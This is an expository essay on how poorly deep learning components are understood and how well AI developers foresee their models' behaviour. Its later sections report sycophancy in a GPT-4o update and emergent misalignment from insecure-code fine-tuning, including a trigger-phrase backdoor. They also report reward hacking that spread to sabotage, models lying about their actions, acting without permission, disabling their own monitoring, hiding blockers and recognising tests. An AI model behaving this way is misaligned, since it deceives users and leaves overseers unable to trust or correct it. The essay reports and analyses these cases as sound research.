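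The remaining objection is that theorists understand only very simple networks, and that language models are far too complicated to understand in the same way. Simon and colleagues agree that a full theory of language models will take a long time. Meanwhile, they put their hopes in "local theories", which explain one part of the system well enough to be useful. μP is one such theory, since it gives a good learning rate for a network that nobody can otherwise explain. It is close to the simple theorems Rahimi asked for in 2017.

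## Experiments on why standard components work

Rahimi had also asked for simple experiments showing what each building block of a network contributes. Researchers have since run many such experiments on the parts found in nearly every large model. Batch normalization turned out to work for reasons other than the one its inventors gave. Gated activation layers were introduced without any explanation of why they work. In a few cases, researchers worked out how a trained network does something and then used the finding to design a better one.

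### Batch normalization

Each layer of a network takes its inputs from the layer below. Training changes all the layers at once, so a later layer has to learn from inputs that keep shifting. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, called this internal covariate shift and argued that it slows training. Their remedy was to rescale every activation, using the batch of examples that the network is processing:

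x̂ = (x − μ) / σ, and then y = γx̂ + β.

Here x is a neuron's activation on one example, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its activations over the batch. The network learns γ and β during training, which lets it use a different scale if that helps. Suppose a neuron's activations on four examples are 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their mean is 5 and standard deviation 2.24, so the rescaled values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If a change in the layer below turns the activations into 14, 18, 22 and 26, the rescaled values stay the same.

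Ioffe and Szegedy designed batch normalization to reduce internal covariate shift, which they thought slowed training. It sped up training as they expected, and a leading image classifier reached its old accuracy in a fourteenth of the steps. Nobody had shown that the shift was what slowed training, even though the work looked like deliberate design. Rahimi complained about this lack of evidence in his 2017 speech. By then, *Normalization Propagation* (2016) had already treated the shift as an established problem and offered another technique for reducing it.

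Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the explanation that batch normalization helps by stabilizing the inputs to each layer. They trained an image classifier with batch normalization but added random noise after each normalization step. The noise had a different mean and spread at every training step, which made the inputs to each layer less stable than in a plain network without batch normalization. The noisy network still trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalization, and much better than the plain one. The same amount of noise stopped the plain network from training at all.

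They also considered a subtler shift, in which an update to the lower layers makes a higher layer's gradient out of date. They compared gradients before and after such updates and found that batch normalization often made the mismatch worse. A 25-layer linear network had almost no mismatch without batch normalization. Adding it made the two gradients almost uncorrelated, yet the network trained far better.

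Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalization makes the loss smoother. When the loss is smooth, the gradient changes little even over a large step, so developers can use larger learning rates. Batch normalization made gradients nearly 100 times more predictable early in training. Other ways of rescaling activations also smoothed the loss and sped up training about as much, even though they made each layer's inputs shift more than in a network without normalization.

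The noise experiment is strong evidence against the original explanation because it manipulated the supposed cause directly. The evidence for smoothness is weaker, because Santurkar and colleagues proved that batch normalization smooths the loss under certain conditions, but not that smoothness accounts for the whole benefit. Smoothness may also result partly from the training settings, since Cohen found that the learning rate affects curvature.

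In 2020 Soham De and Samuel Smith found another effect of batch normalization in networks that add each layer's output to its input. It shrinks what each layer adds at the start of training, so a very deep network begins by behaving like a shallow one, which is easier to train. By 2021, six years after batch normalization was invented, they and two colleagues understood it well enough to replace it. They built image classifiers that achieved its known benefits by other means and matched the best networks that used it.

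*Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations* (2025) reports that there is no consensus on exactly how batch normalization speeds up training and improves generalisation. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches the covariate-shift explanation.

Most language models use a related method that rescales each token's activations separately, without reference to the batch. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) replaced this method with a function that squashes each activation into a fixed range, in a model with 7 billion weights. The model's perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) was 10.0 with the new function and 10.1 with the usual method. This suggests that the model needed some limit on its activations but did not need to calculate averages.

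### Gated activation layers

A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens, with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. A standard feed-forward layer computes a long list of numbers from a token's activations and applies a simple non-linear function to each number. A gated layer computes two lists and multiplies them entry by entry, so each number in one list scales the corresponding number in the other.

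Noam Shazeer of Google compared several gated layers in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). He made them a third narrower than the standard layer so that every model had the same number of weights. The loss on held-out text fell from 1.677 with the standard layer to 1.636 with a version called SwiGLU, which large language models now typically use. Shazeer offered no explanation for the gated layers' success and attributed it, "as all else, to divine benevolence".

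Developers can have good reason to use a component without knowing why it works. In 2021 Sharan Narang and colleagues, also at Google, retested dozens of proposed changes to the transformer in a single codebase. Most brought no meaningful improvement, but gated layers did. Yet in the 7-billion-weight model that Sun and colleagues trained, SwiGLU and an ordinary non-linear function gave the same perplexity, 10.1. Shazeer's improvement was about 4% in perplexity, which would have been large enough to show in that comparison. His models had a different training task, so the results do not contradict each other, but the benefit may depend on other design and training choices.

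Researchers can explain one side effect of gated layers better than they can explain why the layers help. SwiGLU, a gated layer, multiplies two quantities computed from the same activations, so its output can grow with the square of its input. In Meta's language model Llama 2, Sun and colleagues traced a few activations thousands of times larger than normal back to this multiplication. But they also saw very large activations when they trained models with other feed-forward layers.

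### Attention sinks

An attention layer contains many parallel units called heads. For each token, a head gives every token so far a score for relevance, turns the scores into weights, and takes a weighted average of information from those tokens. The function that produces the weights is called softmax. For scores s₁ to sₙ,

weight on token i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ)).

The weights always add up to 1, even if none of the tokens is relevant.

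In many trained models, attention heads put much of their weight on the first token, whatever it is. Xiao, Tian and colleagues found this pattern while trying to run language models on endless text (*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, 2023). Keeping only the most recent tokens saves memory, but the models failed as soon as the first token dropped out. When a Llama 2 model kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, its perplexity was 5,158, which is like guessing at random among 5,158 tokens. When it kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, its perplexity was 5.40. Replacing the first four with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their meaning.

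Xiao and colleagues explained that an attention head's weights must sum to one even when no token is relevant, and that the first token is a convenient place to put the excess because it is visible from every later position. If a head puts 90% of its weight on the first token and that token is removed, the weights on all the others become ten times larger. This explanation led directly to the fix of keeping the first few tokens, which requires no retraining.

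Reasoning from the formula did not always work so well. Miller (2023), in *Attention Is Off By One*, proposed adding 1 to the denominator of the softmax so that the attention weights could add up to less than 1. Xiao and colleagues tried this in a model with 160 million parameters, but the model still relied on its first few tokens. Training with an extra token at the start of every text worked better. When the models kept one initial token, perplexity was 18.01 with this method, 19.90 with Miller's formula and 18.49 for an ordinary model.

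Something similar happens in vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) investigated why DINOv2, an image model from Meta, did badly with a method for locating objects. About 2% of its tokens had activations roughly ten times as large as the rest, and these outliers were mostly in plain background. A probe identified the position of an ordinary patch 42% of the time, but that of an outlier only 23%. Outliers held more information about the image as a whole. A probe given a single token recognised the type of aircraft in a picture 79% of the time if the token was an outlier and 17% if it was ordinary.

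Darcet and colleagues inferred that the network was reusing uninformative patches as scratch space, so they added four blank tokens, called registers, for it to use instead. The outliers disappeared, and on one benchmark the rate of locating objects rose from 35.3% to 55.4%. But the diagnosis did not predict every result. With registers, OpenCLIP, another image model, fell from 38.8% to 37.1% on the same task. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) confirmed several of the findings but also found outliers in small models, whereas Darcet and colleagues had linked them to large ones.

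Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found that fewer than ten neurons drive the outliers in OpenCLIP. They moved the activity of such neurons to one blank token in already trained models, and in DINOv2 this worked about as well as training with registers from the start. This fix depended on knowing the mechanism, because it edits particular neurons. When they silenced the neurons in OpenCLIP instead, its accuracy dropped by about 20%, so the network needs the scratch space.

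The main recent fix for language models came from a search over variants. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared more than thirty variants of models with 15 billion and 1.7 billion weights. They tried gates at five places in the attention layer. A gate multiplies a signal by a number, usually between 0 and 1, that the network computes from its current activations. The best place was just after a head has taken its weighted average, where a gate near 0 lets the head contribute almost nothing. In the larger model, a gate there lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761, while adding at least as many weights elsewhere lowered it to 5.953 at best.

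Qiu and colleagues then looked for the reason by altering the gate:

| Gate after the weighted average | Attention on first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Separate for each head | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| Same for every input | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Unable to fall below one half | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The shared gate brought 85% of the improvement in perplexity but left a large sink, so removing the sink cannot be the main reason for the improvement. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to non-linearity, since a gate lets the attention layer represent more complicated functions. The sink may matter more for long texts. When they extended the models' context to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on a long-text test and the ungated one scored 31.7. They admit they have no rigorous explanation for this.

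In 2023 Yelysei Bondarenko and colleagues had already proposed gates that let attention heads "do nothing", mainly to make models easier to compress. The idea of a gate therefore came partly from an explanation, and the later search showed where a gate works best and that it is worth having in large models. NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) gave the 2025 paper a best paper award, and Alibaba uses the gate in its Qwen3-Next models.

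Sun, LeCun and colleagues tested the explanation further. In their model, gates that respond to the current activations cut a measure of how common sinks are from 46.0% to 4.5%, while fixed gates left it above 41%. Training the model only on predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of preceding text also cut the measure, to 13% or less. They concluded that heads use the sink as a substitute gate, mostly to ignore distant text when nearby words are enough.

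It is unclear how far these results extend. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, could not reproduce the gate's effect in models with about a million weights. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) targets the very large activations instead and reports better results than gates, but it compares the two methods in fine-tuning, whereas Qiu and colleagues used gates from the start of pretraining.

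### Induction heads and tests of recall

In 2021 and 2022, researchers at Anthropic described a circuit that continues patterns from earlier in a text. If "Captain Vasquez" has appeared and "Captain" comes up again, the circuit makes "Vasquez" more probable. An attention head in an early layer adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "Vasquez" carries a record of "Captain". At the second "Captain", a head in a later layer, called an induction head, finds the token with that record and copies it. Catherine Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form abruptly, early in training, just as models get much better at using earlier text. Whether these heads form also depends on the training data.

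The discovery helped people trying to replace attention, which takes a lot of computation on long texts because it compares every token with all the earlier ones. Alternatives that need less computation read a text in order and compress it into a state of fixed size, but they predicted language less well. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues turned the induction pattern into a small test, on which attention scored 100% and an existing alternative scored 36%. They inferred that the alternative lacked the ability to remember particular earlier tokens and to compare tokens across the text. They designed a layer with both abilities, and it scored 100%. On ordinary text, a model built with this layer came within 0.4 of a transformer's perplexity, and a version that kept two attention layers beat the transformer by 1.0.

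A layer with a fixed-size state can still hold only a limited amount of information. It stores each piece of information (a value) under a label (a key), and it can keep the values perfectly separate only if their keys are at right angles. If each key has 128 numbers, at most 128 keys can meet that condition, so storing more pairs causes interference. Simran Arora and colleagues estimated in 2023 that failures of recall accounted for 82% of the perplexity gap between attention and one family of models that need less computation.

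Later designs use the state more economically. The simplest rule adds each new value to whatever the state already holds under the key. If the state holds 3 and the new value is 5, it ends up with 8. The delta rule first retrieves the old value and adds only the difference:

S ← S + k(v − Sᵀk)ᵀ,

where S is the state, k is a key of length 1 and v is the new value. The state now holds 5, as it should. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that uses a refinement called Kimi Delta Attention, which also lets different parts of the state fade at different rates.

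That model has three such layers for every layer of full attention. Kimi K3, a 2026 model with 2.8 trillion weights, has 69 of them and 24 layers of full attention, according to Rizwan and colleagues. Only about a quarter of its layers therefore need memory that grows with the text, which helps it accept a million tokens. Its predecessor used full attention in every layer. A fixed-size state can hold only a limited amount, which is a good reason to keep some full attention.

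Experiments on recall suggested this kind of architecture, but developers still choose the details by comparing trained models. AliceAI's developers compared Kimi Delta Attention with an earlier delta-rule layer in models with 5 to 15 billion weights. Kimi Delta Attention lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points.

Good recall in a small test also does not guarantee a good large model. The Chinese company MiniMax combined full attention with a kind that takes less compute in one model, then returned to full attention throughout in its 2025 successor, M2, because the combination had done worse at multi-step reasoning. Rizwan and colleagues point out that Kimi K3's developers published benchmark scores but did not measure how well the model recalls facts from different places in a very long text.

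### What an ablation can show

Most of these experiments are ablations, in which researchers remove one part of a system, or replace it with something simpler, and train again. If the result gets worse, the part was helping in that system with those settings. The experiment does not reveal why it helped, or whether it would help elsewhere. If two parts do the same job, removing either one alone changes little, so both can look useless.

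The choice of learning rate can also distort the result. In a 48-layer model trained by Qiu and colleagues with a peak learning rate of 0.004, perplexity was 7.288 with the gate and 7.421 without it. At 0.008, it was 7.325 with the gate and 9.195 without it. The gate therefore appears to lower perplexity by either 0.13 or 1.87, depending on the learning rate. A fair comparison uses the best learning rate for each version, which here gives the smaller figure. Methods for transferring learning rates from small models reduce the compute needed for this tuning.

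A new design often changes several things at once, so one part gets credit for another's effect. An earlier system, SwitchHead, used gates to choose among several specialised parts of an attention head. When Qiu and colleagues reduced these to a single part, the system kept substantial gains, which suggests that the gate itself was valuable.

*Winner's Curse?* (2018), which Rahimi presented with D. Sculley and others in Vancouver, blamed such mistakes on a race for record scores. One of its examples was a study in which an old type of language model, once properly tuned, beat its supposed successors. The paper recommended that researchers run ablations, score different kinds of input separately, tune old methods as carefully as new ones, check that a model responds sensibly to altered inputs, and report at least one negative result.

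Some research practices have improved. NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, and Joelle Pineau and colleagues reported that about three-quarters of the papers it accepted that year linked to their code, up from half the year before. Qiu and colleagues checked that their gains did not come only from extra weights, and Rizwan and colleagues reported that they could not reproduce the published effect.

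Unfair comparisons are still common. In 2025 Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford retested new optimizers said to train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as a standard version of Adam. When they tuned every optimizer with equal care, the best were about 1.4 times as fast for models with 100 million weights, but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion. The team blamed the inflated claims partly on poorly tuned baselines, a problem Sculley, Rahimi and colleagues had warned about seven years earlier.

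## How well developers foresee the behaviour of their own models

A developer can find out which of two optimizers is better by comparing them fairly, but a released model combines hundreds of such choices. A company may predict a behaviour before training, detect it in tests before release, or discover it after people have started using the model. Only prediction amounts to deliberate design. The other two are guess-and-check, which works if the tests catch the behaviour before release and fails if they don't.

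### The flattering update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million users a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April and realised by Sunday that something was wrong. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

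OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic. For each update, OpenAI tested many small changes to post-training separately, then combined the promising ones. The changes in this update involved user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things, and one added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

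Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the main reward favours a candid answer over a flattering one by 1 point, and each of three changes shifts the balance towards flattery by 0.4. A team that tested the changes one at a time would approve them all, because the candid answer would still score 0.6 higher in each test. With all three changes in place, the flattering answer scores 0.2 higher, and reinforcement learning makes flattery more common.

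The combined model also did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in its A/B tests, in which a small group of users tried the new version. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. A few expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in the A/B tests liked it. Those tests were poorly suited to catching sycophancy because they relied on much the same signal that had helped to cause it, users' immediate approval.

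OpenAI discovered GPT-4o's sycophancy after release, though its testers had come close to detecting it. Eric Ho argues in Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* that OpenAI had little insight into what it was changing inside the model, and that better tools might have traced the testers' unease to a specific cause. Goodfire sells such tools, and the essay does not demonstrate them on GPT-4o. A simple test that counted how often the model praised bad ideas might have detected the problem, but OpenAI would still have had no way to predict which combination of changes would cause it.

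The company promised to add sycophancy tests and to let poor behaviour block a release. Until then, it had used its hallucination and deception tests mostly to track progress.

### Emergent misalignment

In hindsight, it is easy to see why rewarding approval would produce flattery. In *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025), Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported a much stranger effect of training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. Then they asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. In some answers it said that AI should enslave humans, and in others it praised Nazis or gave dangerous advice.

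Another model scored the answers. On eight questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. On a broader set of questions that the team had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%. The 6% figure is the better guide to how common the behaviour was, because the team had picked the eight questions partly for their interesting answers.

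Two control experiments narrowed down the cause. A model fine-tuned on secure answers to the same kind of request showed no misalignment. Another model was fine-tuned on the same insecure answers, but with requests that asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and it showed practically none. The flaws in the code alone therefore could not have caused the misalignment. It seems to have depended on what the answers implied about the character of whoever was giving them.

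In a further experiment, the team trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a certain phrase. The model then gave misaligned answers about half the time when the phrase was present and almost never otherwise. A developer who did not know the phrase could have tested this model at length and found nothing wrong.

Nobody predicted Betley and colleagues' main result, which they found by accident while studying something else. Before publishing, they showed other researchers a list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. These ratings are better evidence about foresight than most, because the team collected them before the researchers could convince themselves they had expected the results.

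Explanations followed within months. In June 2025 Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to compare models before and after this kind of fine-tuning. They found a feature that was most active on the words of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made an ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. On this account, a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, and training it to give harmful code without warning the user makes it more likely to act like one of the villains. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely undid the damage.

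That account doesn't explain why the model's other behaviour changes too, when it could learn only to write bad code. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues investigated this with models trained on bad medical advice. To make a model give bad advice only about medicine, they had to add a penalty for changing its behaviour elsewhere. Without the penalty, the model learned to be harmful in general, which fitted the data with a smaller change to the weights.

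In November 2025 Anthropic researchers applied the finding from the security-class experiment. They found that a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during training also became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage work. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misalignment disappeared. Within nine months, researchers had drawn a usable rule about interventions from a result that had been a complete surprise, though the rule covers only one kind of surprise and nobody can yet list the others.

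### What OpenAI caught and missed in 2026

By 2026 OpenAI's models were working for hours as agents, using software and websites to complete tasks, so the company had much more behaviour to foresee. In August it tested an upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, internally and said it could not rule out "critical" hacking capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. Even with the model available to test, OpenAI could not determine whether it had these capabilities. A test can show that a model is able to do something, but a model that fails the test may succeed with better instructions or more attempts.

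Two of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Sol and one it had not released, were involved in a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week afterwards. The company then paused some of its largest training runs for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring. It held back certain larger reinforcement learning runs for longer, and restarted one on 28 August.

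GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a developer detecting problems before release. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, and it was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. On 28 September the company abandoned the release because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described two regressions to the Wall Street Journal: the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

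OpenAI evidently had not predicted these regressions, since it had planned an October release. When it launched the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September, it reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, one of the areas that later regressed. Whatever produced that improvement did not reliably carry over to the next version. However, deception in tests did stop a release, as OpenAI had promised after the sycophancy episode that it could.

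In October, OpenAI said that its agents had weakened its safety monitoring in two recent cases and that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

The next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests the new model more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this fault in a section on "blocker deception". OpenAI detected it before release and substantially reduced it by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. The instructions help people who use Codex but do not change the model's weights.

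The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that this is making tests more misleading, so similar scores from one model to the next mean OpenAI is losing ground. The direction of this effect is plausible, but its size is unknown. In 2025 the weakness was that OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. The problem here is different, because a model that recognises a test for honesty could pass it and still be dishonest in ordinary use.

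### Planned improvements and the bias in incident reports

Training mostly has the effects developers plan. Models get better at following instructions and at mathematics when developers train them on those tasks. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI changed the pretraining data and the grading of answers in reinforcement learning to improve alignment. In simulations of more than 54,000 coding tasks of the kind OpenAI's staff assign, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

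OpenAI had good reason to expect an improvement, but learned its size from the simulation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) presents such simulations as a way to forecast misaligned behaviour. They forecast how a finished model will behave in use, but not what a training recipe will produce. A workshop trial of Smeaton's engine could similarly forecast how the engine would perform at a mine.

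Forecasts of that more demanding kind exist for a few abilities. While GPT-4 was still in training, OpenAI recorded predictions of its score on a set of programming problems, based on much smaller models. The predictions were close for most difficulty levels, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. On another test, larger models had been doing steadily worse, and GPT-4 reversed the trend. Developers can sometimes predict scores on well-studied tests in advance, but companies rarely publish comparable forecasts of honesty or restraint.

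Incident reports make developers' foresight look worse than the full record would, because people report surprises and rarely report models that behaved as expected. The number of incidents is a poor measure of foresight without the total number of properties developers tried to foresee. Suppose one company correctly foresees 190 of the 200 properties it cares about, and another foresees 10 of 20. Each has ten surprises to report, although the first was right 95% of the time and the second only half the time.

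Other omissions make the record look better than it is. A fault that a company fixes during training may never become public, and one that nobody has noticed cannot be reported. Companies also choose which test results to put in a launch announcement. To measure foresight properly, a developer would have to write down its predictions about a model's behaviour before training, then publish the failures along with the successes. The incidents are still good evidence that serious surprises happen at a well-funded company that tests heavily. Even a developer whose predictions were right 95% of the time could miss a rare and dangerous failure.

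### What researchers expect

Surveying a broad group of experts avoids the bias towards incidents. In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Only 20% of those who answered thought it more likely than not that users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. About 69% thought it likely that leading systems in 2043 would often behave in ways that surprise people.

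The first question defined "true reasons" as the AI correctly explaining its own internal process in a way that people can understand, so a respondent could doubt that a chatbot will explain itself accurately to its users and still expect researchers to work out the reasons with other tools. The question also concerned single choices, not whether developers would be able to predict a model's general behaviour. Only about 15% of the researchers the team contacted took part.

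The answers to two other questions in the same survey show how fragile such forecasts are. The combined forecast gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. It gave even odds for the full automation of every occupation only by 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks. A year earlier, the forecast for tasks had been 2060.

Researchers also misjudge each other's opinions. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues asked specialists in language processing whether scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in their field. About 17% agreed, but on average the respondents had guessed that 47% would. Prominent people can evidently make an opinion seem more common than it is, which is a reason to prefer surveys to quotations from famous researchers.

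Testimony is most reliable when it concerns what the speaker has tried and failed to do. OpenAI says it cannot explain why its agents weakened its monitoring. It is in a position to know this and has little to gain from admitting it. It has much less authority on what nobody will be able to explain in 2028.

### Research done by AI

Developers are now delegating much of the work of developing models to the models themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a rise from 13% to 35%. Part of the gain may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to delegate.

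*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded in 79% of the tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed in 75% of those that involved code for running models. OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' research judgement. They said that people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex helped to generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also tentatively reports that open-ended research remains hard for agents, though its writers acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in this debate.

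Agents could widen the gap between practice and understanding by making guess-and-check easier. An agent that tries a thousand variants of a layer and keeps the best will often end up with something like SwiGLU, which works, though nobody can explain why. It may also keep a variant that only appears to help. If none of the thousand variants has any effect, and chance moves the loss by about 0.01 from one run to the next, the best-scoring variant will still appear to lower the loss by about 0.03, which is more than AliceAI's developers gained from Kimi Delta Attention.

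Speed is a further problem. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Researchers took six years to understand batch normalization well enough to replace it. If new methods arrive twice as fast and explanations do not, the number of unexplained components in use will grow. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, worries about the pace for broader reasons. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September he called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

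The same cheap labour could instead go into explanation. An agent can rerun the winning variant ten times to check whether it won by luck, and tune the old method as carefully as the new one. Sculley, Rahimi and others accused researchers in 2018 of skipping this work. The uneven results at OpenAI suggest that agents are already better at such well-defined tasks than at deciding what is worth explaining. But companies pay for better models, so agents will do these tasks only if someone asks them to.

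AI may also produce theory directly. In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This result makes it harder to argue that the mathematics of learning will be too difficult for AI. Proofs that aren't written in such a language still take work to check. In October, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results, and a day later it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. A theory of learning also has to match experiments on real networks, which a proof checker cannot confirm.

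Simon and colleagues want a theory that is intuitive as well as accurate, and they argue that regulators will struggle to govern a technology that nobody can clearly describe. These reasons suggest a reply to the objection that people don't need to develop a theory because AI will understand itself first. A theory that only machines could follow would not be intuitive to people or give regulators a clear description, even if all its predictions were correct.

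Developers could still use such a theory for deliberate design. Cornish engineers relied on regularities they could not explain, and a long record of correct predictions would be a good reason to trust a formula that no person understood. But the record would have to come from people or instruments independent of the AI under study. GPT-6.1 Astra did not always report its own actions honestly, and reports from a model like that could not be the only evidence that a theory of its behaviour was right.

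## How much of a trained network can be read

Nobody assigned jobs to the parts of a language model, so a developer who wants to design those parts must first find them. Neurons are the obvious candidates, but for several years most interpretability researchers thought they were the wrong place to look. In October and November 2026, researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic argued that this view was largely mistaken.

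Reading a network can mean naming a part, for example by finding that a neuron is active on text about Colorado. It can also mean using that name to predict what the model will do with new text. A third meaning, the one deliberate design depends on, is changing the part and reliably getting the intended behaviour. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. A neuron's name may be accurate but too vague to predict anything, and researchers can sometimes steer a model along a direction that nobody has explained.

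### Superposition

In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to seemingly unrelated things. Their leading explanation for such neurons was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and the directions overlap.

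Suppose that a layer has two neurons and needs to represent three concepts. It can space their directions 120 degrees apart:

- concept A: (1, 0)
- concept B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- concept C: (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron responds to all three concepts, so it looks polysemantic. To detect A, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in A's direction, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. If only A is present, the total is 1. If only B is present, the total is −0.5, which correctly becomes 0. But if A and B are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the layer detects A at half strength. Superposition therefore works well only when concepts rarely occur together.

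In 2022, Anthropic researchers trained small networks that behaved this way. A layer with thousands of neurons has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has neurons. If large models use these extra directions, the concepts that share a neuron may be unrelated, and a list of what the neuron responds to reveals little about its function.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, if a layer with two neurons represents only two concepts, as directions along the diagonals, both neurons will respond to both concepts.

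### What sparse autoencoders delivered

Sparse autoencoders were an attempt to recover the separate concepts. The autoencoder turns a model's activations x into a much longer list of numbers h, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

x̂ = Wh + b.

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and each entry of h gives that feature's strength. In a common version, training minimises

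‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|h₁| + |h₂| + …),

where the first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations and the second penalises active features. In 2023 Anthropic tried the method on a one-layer language model. An annotator scored how well a hypothesis could explain each neuron or feature, up to a maximum of 14. The median neuron scored 0 and the median feature 12.

In *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), an annotated rap about interpretability methods, Christopher Potts of Stanford University identifies two basic problems with sparse autoencoders. First, the rebuilt activations never quite match the originals, and strengthening the penalty that keeps most features inactive makes the match worse. Second, the features are not unique. An autoencoder could represent "dog" as one feature with strength 6 or as two identical features with strength 3 each, and the penalty would be the same. Potts also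 estimates that the computation to train one public collection of sparse autoencoders would cost over $200,000.

Bushnaq (2024) reports in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing one layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually made a language model no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. The autoencoder therefore leaves out much of what the model gained in the last part of its training. Researchers have also found that autoencoders trained on networks with random weights produce features that score well on common measures of interpretability, so a good score doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the network learned.

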